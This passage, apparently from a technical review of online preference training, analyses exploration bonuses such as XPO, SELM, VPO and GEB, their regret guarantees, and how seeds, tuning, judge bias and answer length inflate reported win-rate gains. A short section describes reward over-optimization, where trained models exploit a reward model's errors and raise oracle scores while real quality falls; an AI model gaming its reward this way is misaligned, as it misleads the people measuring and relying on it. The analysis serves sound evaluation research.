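| $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

From the first step, the $-\pi$ and arctanh bonuses shift probability away from the common answer. This improves on XPO's bonus, which shifts none at that step. The $1/\pi$ bonus satisfies the optimism condition, but it pushes down the probability of the rare answer the most.

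Li, Oh and Li nonetheless found more exploration with all three versions of GEB. Models trained with GEB sampled more answers that have low probability under the reference model. In a simulated choice among 1,000 options, with the best one in a rarely sampled region, DPO settled on a worse option, while all three GEB versions found the best. The simulation shows an advantage over having no bonus, but it did not include XPO, SELM or VPO, so it does not show whether the new formulas improve on the old ones.

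An implementation detail may explain why formulas that push the model in such different ways behave alike. GEB computes its bonus only on rejected answers, to avoid making preferred answers less likely. Li, Oh and Li describe this restriction as common in earlier work and argue that it preserves optimism because rejected answers lie in low-probability regions. That argument is hard to accept because the model has just sampled those answers, so they are unlikely to be especially rare for it. If they were rare, the bonus would make them rarer still. On rejected answers, every one of these bonuses amounts to an extra penalty on the loser of each pair. This may well improve training, and the probability taken from the loser does go to other answers, but the penalty depends on which answer lost and hardly at all on which answers the model has yet to try.

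## What theory says about training without a bonus

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without a bonus can need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$. Two later papers prove that training without a bonus learns quickly, but their guarantees contain constants that are also exponential in $1/\beta$, so the results don't conflict. The later guarantees describe what happens as the number of rounds grows with $\beta$ fixed, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as $\beta$ shrinks.

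### A two-answer problem on which online DPO stalls

Xie and colleagues use a single prompt with two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. The reference model gives the better answer a probability of only $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and the only models available in training are the reference model and the optimal one.

Online DPO starts at the reference model and usually draws the common answer twice. A pair of identical answers gives every model the same DPO loss, $\log 2$, so its label carries no information. The proof breaks this tie in favour of the reference model. Gradient training would do the same, since the gradient on such a pair is zero. The model therefore stays where it is until the better answer turns up by chance. With a probability of a little over one third,

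$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{(t)}) \ge \frac{1}{8} \quad \text{in every round up to} \quad T = \frac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

where $\pi^{(t)}$ is the model in round $t$ and each round adds one labelled pair. The result covers values of beta below about 0.087.

| Beta | Reference probability of the better answer | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 percent | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 percent | 259 |
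| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

A stall of six pairs is harmless, but a stall of 134,000 pairs is more than twice as long as the entire three-round experiment in the same paper, which used about 60,000 prompts. That experiment's beta of 0.1 does not rule out a long stall, because reward and beta affect the stall only through their ratio. Rewards of 10 and 5 with a beta of 0.1 produce the same stall as rewards of 1 and 1/2 with a beta of 0.01.

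On this problem, the XPO bonus lowers the loss of any model that makes the common answer less likely, so it breaks the tie in favour of the optimal model after one round, however small $\alpha$ is. The example favours the bonus because the optimal model is the only alternative to the reference model. With more models to choose from, training would need more labels to determine whether the rare answer was good.

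The example is also unfavorable to plain training because it has no intermediate answers through which the model could improve step by step. Plain training stalls this way only if a good answer is rare and labels on the common answers do not make it more likely.

### Coverability and the guarantee for XPO

The guarantee for XPO depends on a quantity called coverability. For a class of models $\Pi$ and a single prompt, it is

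$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\, \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \sup_{y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ can be any distribution over answers. Coverability is small if one distribution gives reasonable probability to every answer that any model in the class might make likely. The algorithm does not need this distribution as an input. With one prompt, the formula reduces to the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability that any model in the class gives each answer.

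In the two-answer problem this sum is at most 2, whatever the value of beta. Measuring coverage from the reference model gives a very different number. At a beta of 0.01, the optimal model makes the better answer about 268,000 times as likely as the reference model does. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration grow with this second kind of number, while the guarantee for XPO grows with the first. After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best model found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

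$$(V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi| T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class, and $V$ limits how far the models' implied rewards can stray from zero. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many labels. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is absent, and this is the theoretical advantage over online DPO.

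The guarantee is less informative about real language models than it looks. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, and the right $\alpha$ depends on the coverability, which nobody knows in practice. Coverability can also be enormous. For a class that can represent any behaviour, it equals the number of possible answers, which is $10^{500}$ for answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Xie and colleagues partly address this with a more general version of the theorem, in which the corresponding quantity is roughly $d$ when rewards are linear in $d$ known features, however many answers there are.

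XPO's guarantee removes one exponential dependence but keeps another, the factor $e^{2R}$, which remains in both versions. The number of labels grows with the square of this factor, which multiplies it by about 55 when rewards range over one point and by about 485 million when they range over five.

### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

Theorists usually measure online learning by regret, the total shortfall over all rounds:

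$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{(t)}) \big]$$

A method that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. In ordinary bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that regret grows only like $\log T$ in preference training with a KL penalty, even without a bonus. Their algorithm fits a reward function to all labels so far, then adopts the model that is exactly optimal for it. They call this greedy because it uses the fitted rewards without adjustment, but the model still samples its answers at random. Each pair contains one answer from the current model and one from the reference model.

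The KL penalty helps in two ways. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every model that could be optimal gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Any answer the reference model can produce therefore remains possible, and random sampling always has some chance of correcting a mistake. Second, the penalty reduces the loss from small errors. The shortfall in a round is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error in the fitted reward, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it can be proportional to the error itself. Squared errors shrink roughly like $1/t$, so the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly no faster than $\log T$.

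The same two facts put beta into the constant. For the Bradley-Terry model, the proof ends with

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{4}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how many times new pairs can surprise the learner. The factor in front is about 80 at a beta of 1 and about 53 billion at a beta of 0.1. A round's shortfall can never exceed 2 in this setting, so at a beta of 0.1 the bound says nothing useful until training has run for tens of billions of rounds.

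Wu and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic methods avoid an extra factor of this kind, and they leave open whether the factor is necessary for greedy sampling. The two-answer problem largely answers this question. Suppose their algorithm has two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that scores both answers equally. The second function leads to the reference model, and pairs of identical answers cannot distinguish the two functions, so the algorithm stalls just as online DPO does. At a beta of 0.01, its regret can reach about 17,000 before it learns anything. Some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is therefore unavoidable, although the true exponent may be far smaller than the one in the proof.

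### Simulations against optimistic baselines

Wu and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with optimism in a simulation. Each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ was a list of five numbers between 0 and 1. The six possible answers stayed fixed, and each round drew a new prompt at random. The true reward was $x^\top W y$, where $W$ is a random 5-by-5 matrix the algorithm had to learn from simulated Bradley-Terry labels. The optimistic versions added a bonus proportional to the statistical uncertainty of each answer's reward, with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. This uncertainty has an exact formula in a linear problem, so the comparison did not rely on the approximations needed for language models. Beta was 1, and they repeated each experiment five times.

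In one set of simulations, regret grew at nearly the same rate with and without the bonus, though greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. A second set dropped the assumption of hidden rewards and gave similar results. Its baselines replaced the bonus with a small tournament that picked the best of several candidates as the second answer. Greedy sampling also converged in further runs at betas of 1/2 and 1/3, but these runs had no optimistic baseline.

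The small gap fits the theory, though the setting is very favourable to greedy sampling. With six answers and a beta of 1, a good answer is unlikely to go unsampled for long. Rewards in this simulation average about 3, while the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the penalty was somewhat weaker than the value of beta suggests. The setting was still far from the conditions under which online DPO stalls for thousands of rounds, and five repeats are too few to measure a small difference well.

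### Constant regret when only the top answer counts

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains an even stronger result by changing the definition of regret. Kang's "temperature-zero regret" measures how much less reward the answer ranked first by the fitted reward function earns than the best answer, regardless of the probabilities the model gives to its answers. For greedy online training, the expected total loss stays below a fixed constant, however long training runs. The result also covers online DPO, provided that each update finds the exact minimum over a matching class of models.

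The main assumption is a margin. Under every reward function that training considers, the best answer must beat all others by at least some fixed amount on virtually every prompt. The class must also contain the true reward function and satisfy a technical condition called compactness. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Because of the margin and compactness, a fitted reward function either chooses correctly on virtually all prompts or loses at least some fixed amount on average.
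2. Any function that loses this much also predicts labels measurably worse than the true one.
3. The probability that such a function still fits the data best therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels.
4. The sum of these falling probabilities over all rounds is finite.

A margin is plausible for arithmetic problems with one correct answer, if one ignores differences in wording. It is less plausible for everyday requests, where many answers are about equally good. Kang argues that users cannot reliably tell such answers apart. That may justify ignoring small losses, but the theorem holds only if there is a margin.

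Beta enters the proof at the third step. The proof measures how badly a wrong reward function predicts labels on pairs from the reference model, but training uses pairs from the current model. Converting between the two makes the bound on the learning time grow like $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest reward in absolute value after subtracting the reference model's average. With $B = 1$, this factor is about 3,000 at a beta of 1 and more than $10^{34}$ at a beta of 0.1. Poor coverage by the reference model increases the bound further, because if two reward functions disagree only about an answer that the reference model rarely writes, few reference pairs can distinguish them.

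Even with constant regret, training can therefore go a very long time without sampling the better answer. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers a 10 percent probability. Their true rewards are again 1 and 1/2, and the only other candidate reward function differs only in scoring the better answer at 0. Each function scores one answer clearly higher, so the margin condition holds. In about 7 percent of runs, the first pair contains both answers and the common one wins by chance. The wrong function then fits the data better, and at a beta of 0.05 the next model gives the better answer a probability of about 1 in 200,000. If both answers in each pair come from the current model, as in Kang's algorithm, the better answer takes about 100,000 rounds on average to appear again.

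Here the reference model covered the good answer well, but greedy updates made it rare. If one answer in each pair came from the reference model, as in Wu and colleagues' method, the good answer would appear in about one in ten pairs without any bonus. This supports Xie and colleagues' warning that drawing both answers from the current model can stop exploration even when coverage is good.

Kang tests the theory on a version of the simulation by Wu and colleagues, with a reference model that chooses uniformly among the six answers. Over 50 runs at each of three betas (1, 1/2 and 1/3), the loss from the top-ranked answer fell to nearly zero well before round 100. Kang searched through 47 random problems to find one with a clear margin on all prompts, and did not test any optimistic method. The curves labelled online DPO come from the same runs as those for reward-model training, so they are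 not separate evidence.

The new measure of regret also removes much of the difficulty that exploration is supposed to address. Regret is zero once the reward function ranks the right answer first among all the answers the reference model could produce. But a deployed language model has to write that answer, and no one can search through all possible answers to find it. Kang's results for offline training point to the same limitation. Labels on reference answers alone make the expected loss fall exponentially, and the offline bound is better than the online one because it needs no conversion between models. Since the theory makes offline training look at least as good as online training, it leaves out whatever produces the online advantage in experiments.

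### Bonuses that lead to uninformative comparisons

Adding an optimism bonus does not guarantee efficient exploration either. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that a bonus can direct training toward comparisons that do not resolve the uncertainty the bonus is based on.

Their first example concerns VPO, which rewards uncertainty relative to a fixed calibration distribution but draws both answers from the current model. One of three possible answers has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. The calibration distribution puts more than half its weight on the good answer. If the first pair contains only bad answers, their rewards relative to the good answer remain uncertain, so the bonus raises the probability of both and makes the good answer exponentially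 rare. The next pairs compare the two bad answers with each other, so the model learns nothing about how either compares with the good one.

With a probability of at least 16 percent, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for up to $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method considers possible. For $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 11,000 rounds. A plain method that did not change the probabilities of unseen answers would probably have found the good answer within the first few pairs. The example depends on an unfortunate calibration distribution, but it shows that a bonus can cause a stall that plain training would avoid.

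XPO avoids this mismatch by comparing the current model's answer with one from the reference model. Li and Yan construct a second example, in which this rule works poorly. The reference model nearly always gives a terrible answer with a reward of 0, while two rare answers have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. Both rare answers beat the terrible one almost every time, so the labels hardly distinguish them. The same problem led Chen and colleagues to SE-POPO.

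This failure can last for about $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds if the rare answers are rare enough. The proven shortfall is only 0.01, with a probability of at least 1/64, so the result is much weaker than the one for VPO. It does show that an exponential dependence on the reward range, like the factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's guarantee, is not just an artifact of loose analysis. This dependence comes partly from the choice of opponent, although Xie and colleagues had called it intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. SE-POPO, whose opponent improves along with the model, has a guarantee that grows only polynomially with the reward range.

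Li and Yan also change the opponent during training. Their algorithm compares answers from the current and previous models and measures optimism relative to the current model. They prove that regret grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for small $\beta$, with no exponential factors. The analysis treats every answer as a separate option, and the bound grows with the square of the number of answers. To be very informative about language models, the analysis would need a way to share information between similar answers.

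The guarantees differ in both the sampling rule and the factor that can make them useless in practice:

| Method | Source of the two answers | Growth of regret | Factor that can become very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Current and reference models | About $\sqrt{T}$ | $e^{2R}$ and coverability |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Current and reference models | $\log T$ | $e^{2/\beta}$ |
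| Greedy, top answer only (Kang) | Current model for both | Constant | $e^{8B/\beta}$ |
| Moving calibration (Li and Yan) | Current and previous models | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ | Number of answers, squared |

### Where a bonus should change the measurements

A bonus can help most with answers that are too rare for plain sampling to find but that the optimal model would give often. $\beta$ limits how many such answers exist, because when rewards span a range of $R$, the optimal model can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$.

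For $R = 1$ and a beta of 0.1, this limit is about 22,000. An answer that the optimal model gives at least half the time must therefore have a probability of at least 1 in 44,000 under the reference model. A run with 20,000 pairs draws 40,000 answers, so even plain sampling from the reference model would have about a 60 percent chance of producing such an answer, which leaves very little for a bonus to help discover. If rewards range over five points instead, or beta is 0.02, the limit rises to about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the optimal model could depend on answers that plain sampling would never find.

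These figures are rough. Real runs spread their samples over many prompts, so the relevant probability is that of a kind of answer that can recur across prompts, such as a particular way of solving equations. One or two noisy labels may also be too few for the model to learn from. Still, the calculation implies that a study's beta is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of its rewards. Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so small betas are used in practice.

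If the theory is a good guide, a bonus should help more as beta falls relative to the reward range, and mainly on prompts where the starting model almost never succeeds. Its main effect should be to reduce the number of labels needed. Plain training can catch up once it has found the good answers, so two methods that differ at 20,000 labels may end at the same win rate. A bonus should make little difference on everyday requests that the starting model already answers well some of the time. A consistent gain there would probably have another cause, such as the extra penalty on rejected answers that many implementations apply.

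In these examples, drawing the second answer from a different model can end a stall or cause one, with or without a bonus. An experiment that changes both the bonus and the source of the second answer therefore cannot show which change produced a gain.

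## How large a difference must be to count as a gain

Many of the gains that papers report for exploration are a few points of win rate. XPO's final lead over plain iterative DPO, for example, is about two points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other random choices, can change the win rate on either benchmark by as much as 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead.

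### Error from the choice of prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a small sample of the requests users might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the size of this error with every score. If each prompt ends in a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

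The standard error is 1.6 points for a win rate of 28 percent on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 2.0 points for 26 percent on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. A 95 percent interval is about plus or minus two standard errors, so an AlpacaEval 2 score of 28 is compatible with a true win rate of 25 to 31 percent.

The formula is only approximate for AlpacaEval 2, because the judge gives a probability that an answer is better, and these fractional scores vary less than wins and losses. The length-controlled win rate also comes from a regression. Still, the AlpacaEval documentation lists a standard error of 1.5 points for a model with a 26.5 percent win rate on the benchmark's first version, close to what the formula gives.

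The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.8 on Arena-Hard. But both models answer the same prompts, and this helps. When GPT-4's answer to a prompt is excellent, both models probably lose to it, and the prompt has no effect on the difference between them. Miller's formula for a paired comparison accounts for this:

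$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\, \text{SE}_A\, \text{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls back to 1.6 and 2.0 points, so the 95 percent margins are about 3 and 4 points.

A two-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is a net gain of about 16 prompts out of 805. Suppose the exploring model wins 110 prompts that the plain model loses, loses 94 that the plain model wins, and gets the same result as the plain model on the other 601. If a coin flip decided which model won each of those 204 prompts, the standard error of the net gain would be $\sqrt{204}$, or about 14 prompts, so a lead of 16 would not be unusual.

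This calculation requires the results for each prompt, which readers cannot recover from two averages. For papers that test many bonuses at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models. Published error bars may also be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing from the same year found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60 percent, so the real errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

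Even very different models can be hard to separate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, computed 95 percent intervals by resampling the judgments 100 times. The two models' intervals overlapped for 13 percent of pairs on Arena-Hard and 17 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Most of those pairs were separately developed models. An exploring model and its baseline share a starting model, prompts and nearly all of the training loss, so their scores should usually be much closer.

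### Variation between training runs

The sampling error over prompts is enough to judge which of two finished models is better. Comparing two training methods also requires an estimate of the variation between training runs, because each model is only one of many that its method could have produced. Testing one model on a million prompts would measure that model almost perfectly, but it would not show how much the results vary between seeds.

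Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks building new training data to improve a model's reasoning in Greek before they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting, and they estimate that variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. Two runs were nearly identical and one partly collapsed, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain. They also used supervised fine-tuning, whose results may vary more or less between runs than those of preference optimization.

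An appendix to *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is a closer match. It compares two offline preference methods, SimPO and GAPO, by their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. GAPO, the paper's own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking changes easily when the model's weights change.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Seed used in development |
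|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 | 1.37 | 32.10 |
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 | 0.72 | 35.70 |

SimPO's best and worst runs differ by 2.6 points. The 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues warn of suggest slightly more variation in online training. If that range is the widest gap among a handful of runs, the standard deviation is probably between 1.5 and 2 points. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* reports smaller standard deviations, 0.5 to 1.3 points across five repeats of each experiment, but for a different measure, win rate over the starting model. That test averages over 64 answers per prompt, which removes most of the randomness of sampling single answers.

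With a standard deviation of 1.37 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.9 points from training alone. Adding the paired error over prompts raises it to about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. That figure is slightly too high because it counts the randomness in sampling answers twice. Still, with one run of each method, a lead must be roughly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

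A lead on two benchmarks is weaker evidence of a gain than it appears. If a lucky seed produces a better model, that model will tend to score higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A lead that persists from the second round to the third is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the third round starts from the second round's model or reuses its data.

More seeds are the remedy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs $n$ that each method needs:

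$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods. With this many runs, a test at the 5 percent level has a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| True difference | Runs per method if $s = 1.37$ | Runs per method if $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40 | 84 |
| 2 points | 10 | 21 |
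| 3 points | 5 | 10 |
| 4 points | 3 | 6 |

The smallest numbers are too low, since three runs also give a poor estimate of $s$. Comparing methods on the same seeds can make a gain easier to detect. GAPO beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on the three seeds, and these differences vary much less than the separate scores would suggest. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on translating a model's internal states into words, also compares runs within each seed. Across five seeds, it reports an average gain from DPO of 0.089 on one of its scores, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

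Matching seeds probably helps less in online training. A plain run and an exploring run with the same seed can share their first batch of answers, but after one update their models differ, so they generate different answers and train on different data from then on.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers must choose the strength of an exploration bonus ($\alpha$ in most of the formulas above), a setting the plain baseline doesn't have. If they try several strengths and report the best result, the exploring method gets several chances at a lucky run while the baseline gets one.

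In the main experiments on GEB, Li, Oh and Li tried five strengths of the bonus, from 1 down to $10^{-8}$, and reported the best result. If the bonus had no effect and the five runs differed only by chance, with standard deviation $s$, the best would still lie 1.16$s$ above the mean on average. GEB also has three versions, so a reader who picks the best version is picking the best of fifteen runs, which would lie 1.74$s$ above the mean on average.

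| Equally good runs tried | Expected lead of the best over the mean | In points, if $s = 1.37$ | Chance that the best beats one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 1.16$s$ | 1.6 | 83 percent |
| 15 | 1.74$s$ | 2.4 | 94 percent |

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share a seed share some of their luck, which makes the advantage smaller.

The calculation shows how large a lead tuning could produce, but it isn't evidence that tuning produced GEB's lead. Some search over the bonus's strength is legitimate, because a bonus that is too strong can damage training and one that is too weak does nothing. The five repeats offer a partial check, since luck in the original selection should mostly disappear when the experiments are run again. Under the usual KL penalty, GEB's average win rates were 0.1 to 0.4 points lower in the repeats than in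 the main results. The plain baseline also dropped, by 0.9 points with one starting model and 0.2 with the other, so selection seems to have added very little to the gap in those tests.

Other papers give readers less information for judging a gain. XPO's experiment set the bonus strength separately for each of its three rounds, with zero in the last. Xie and colleagues do not report how many such schedules they tried.

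Development can favour a method even without a formal search, because researchers keep changing the method until it works on the seed they are using. GAPO scored 35.70 on its development seed, higher than in any of its three later runs. Its lead over SimPO was 3.6 points on that seed and averaged 3.1 points on the others. We can't tell from one seed whether development caused the difference, but the later seeds give the more trustworthy estimate.

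### When the training oracle also grades the result

Suppose a reward model gives half a point too much to any answer that ends with a friendly offer of more help. A model trained on its labels will learn to add such offers. If the same reward model then grades the answers, the win rate will rise even though the answers are no better for readers.

One method may find the reward model's errors sooner than another, which matters when comparing them. An exploration bonus could make this problem worse because it pushes the model being trained toward unusual answers, and the reward model has probably seen few of those in training. An unusual answer that wins may actually be better, or the reward model may be overrating it.

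In the GEB experiments, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B labelled the training pairs. The same model apparently also produced the average reward and win rate reported for held-out prompts from the training dataset. The paper's AlpacaEval 2 results use GPT-4 as the judge and are better evidence of general quality.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some models trained hard against a weak oracle reached win rates above 90 percent while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. This is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Such a model would rank first in a comparison that reported only the oracle's win rate.

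A different judge removes the direct conflict but has its own preferences. In Lanchantin and colleagues' results, changing the GPT-4 judge was enough to reverse the order of online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard paper tested four judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The judges' agreement with the human ranking, taking confidence intervals into account, ranged from 66 to 91 percent.

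More recent work suggests that judges need testing on several separate properties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures accuracy, bias, and whether different judges make the same mistakes. Adding a second judge helps little if its errors match the first one's. GPT-4 may be less independent of open reward models than it appears, because many of them were trained partly on GPT-4's labels.

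*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement rates overstated their ability by 33 to 41 points compared with rates corrected for chance agreement. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked again often strongly preferred the answer in a particular position. Repeating the judgment therefore reveals random error but can miss a bias completely.

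If a judge picks the wrong answer 20 percent of the time at random, a real difference of 5 points shrinks to 3, so random error can hide a gain. Bias in the judge can create a false gain, and adding prompts or seeds will only make that gain look more certain.

### Answer length

Length is the bias that matters most for exploration bonuses, because several of them tend to lengthen answers. Both model judges and people have often preferred longer answers. In AlpacaEval's data, when the lengths clearly differed, human annotators chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time and an early GPT-4 judge chose it 68 percent of the time.

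Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model can exploit this. GPT-4's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3 percent when it asked for detail. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta_{\text{len}})}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\, \gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

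The first term measures the model's overall quality relative to the baseline. The second depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation, and levels off when the difference is large. The third accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

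The correction is incomplete. With the same two instructions, GPT-4's length-controlled rate still moved from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a range of 23 to 29 percent for one Llama-3-8B model when only the length instructions changed. This may be partly because the regression estimates the effect of length from differences between prompts. If a model makes all its answers longer by a similar amount, the regression cannot easily separate the extra length from better quality.

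The swings in those tests came from instructions designed to change length, so the 4 percent increase in length that Chen and colleagues saw with XPO and SE-POPO probably affects scores far less. It could still account for some of a two-point gain, particularly on the standard version of Arena-Hard, which has no length correction. Newer judges may reduce the problem. *Reliability without Validity* found very little length bias in any of its 21 judges, whereas studies in 2023 reported large effects. But that finding does not make older comparisons more reliable, because their scores came from earlier GPT-4 judges.

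### What a convincing comparison needs

A convincing test of an exploration bonus changes only the bonus. The runs with and without it start from the same model, draw the two answers in each pair from the same sources, and use the same number of labels. The label count should include every comparison used to choose a best-and-worst pair. The test also needs results at several label counts to show whether a lead lasts.

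The baseline should get as many tuning runs as the exploring method, perhaps varying beta or the learning rate. Researchers can then choose settings on separate prompts and retrain with new seeds. If runs vary as much as SimPO's did, about ten seeds per method would be enough to detect a two-point gain, and three to five would be enough for a gain of three or four points. The final judge should come from a different model family than the oracle, and the results should include answer lengths and a check on general abilities.

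Few research groups can afford ten online runs per method with an 8-billion-parameter model. Agreement among several smaller studies can partly make up for having fewer runs, as long as the studies use different judges and researchers also publish the runs in which the bonus had no effect.

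## First ablations with the bonus switched on and off

An ablation removes one component of a method and keeps everything else the same, to measure what that component contributes. The SELM, XPO and VPO papers (all May 2024) and the COPO paper (January 2025) each compared their method with iterative DPO. The final models trained with the bonus mostly scored about two points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but only the XPO and SELM papers trained their own baseline for that benchmark.

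### The setups and their baselines

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in the public training pipeline of Dong and colleagues. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. Each of three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts. The current model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a preference model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner. The starting model remained the reference in every round, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The baseline used the same procedure with the bonus strength $\alpha$ set to zero.

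According to an appendix, both answers in each pair came from the current model. Sampling this way makes the ablation cleaner, because the runs differ only in the bonus, but it leaves XPO's own sampling rule untested.

SELM's experiments used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 prompts with two ranked answers each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained two models, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, had learned only from example answers, so they first gave it one round of ordinary DPO. Llama, Meta's finished chat model, had already been through preference training. They then trained each model for three rounds with the bonus and, separately, for three rounds without it. The oracle was PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters.

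Zhang, Yu and colleagues tuned the baseline for SELM more carefully than most. They searched over the number of rounds, the batch size, the learning rate and the method of building pairs to find good settings for iterative DPO, then trained SELM with the same settings. They chose $\alpha$ from four values by average reward on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They did not use AlpacaEval 2 for this choice, so the search over $\alpha$ gave SELM little direct advantage on that benchmark.

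VPO and COPO borrowed this setup and apparently the baseline scores too. The February 2025 revision of VPO says that its DPO figures for Zephyr come from the SELM paper. COPO describes DPO and SELM as baselines with the same settings as in that paper, without saying that the results were copied. But all of COPO's DPO and SELM scores, on two chat benchmarks and six academic ones, match the published figures to the last digit. Fresh training runs would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers.

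| Method | Starting model | Prompts | Oracle | Source of the DPO scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | About 20,000 new ones per round | 8-billion-parameter preference model | Own run |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, split between rounds | PairRM | Own runs |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | UltraFeedback, split between rounds | PairRM | SELM paper |
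| COPO | Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, split between rounds | PairRM | Identical to the SELM paper |

A copied baseline can differ from the new method in many ways besides the bonus, including software versions, how test answers were sampled and when the judge scored them. The starting models may differ too. Cen and colleagues ran the preparatory round of DPO on Zephyr themselves but list the SELM paper's score for the resulting model. Their table does not show how good their own model was before VPO training.

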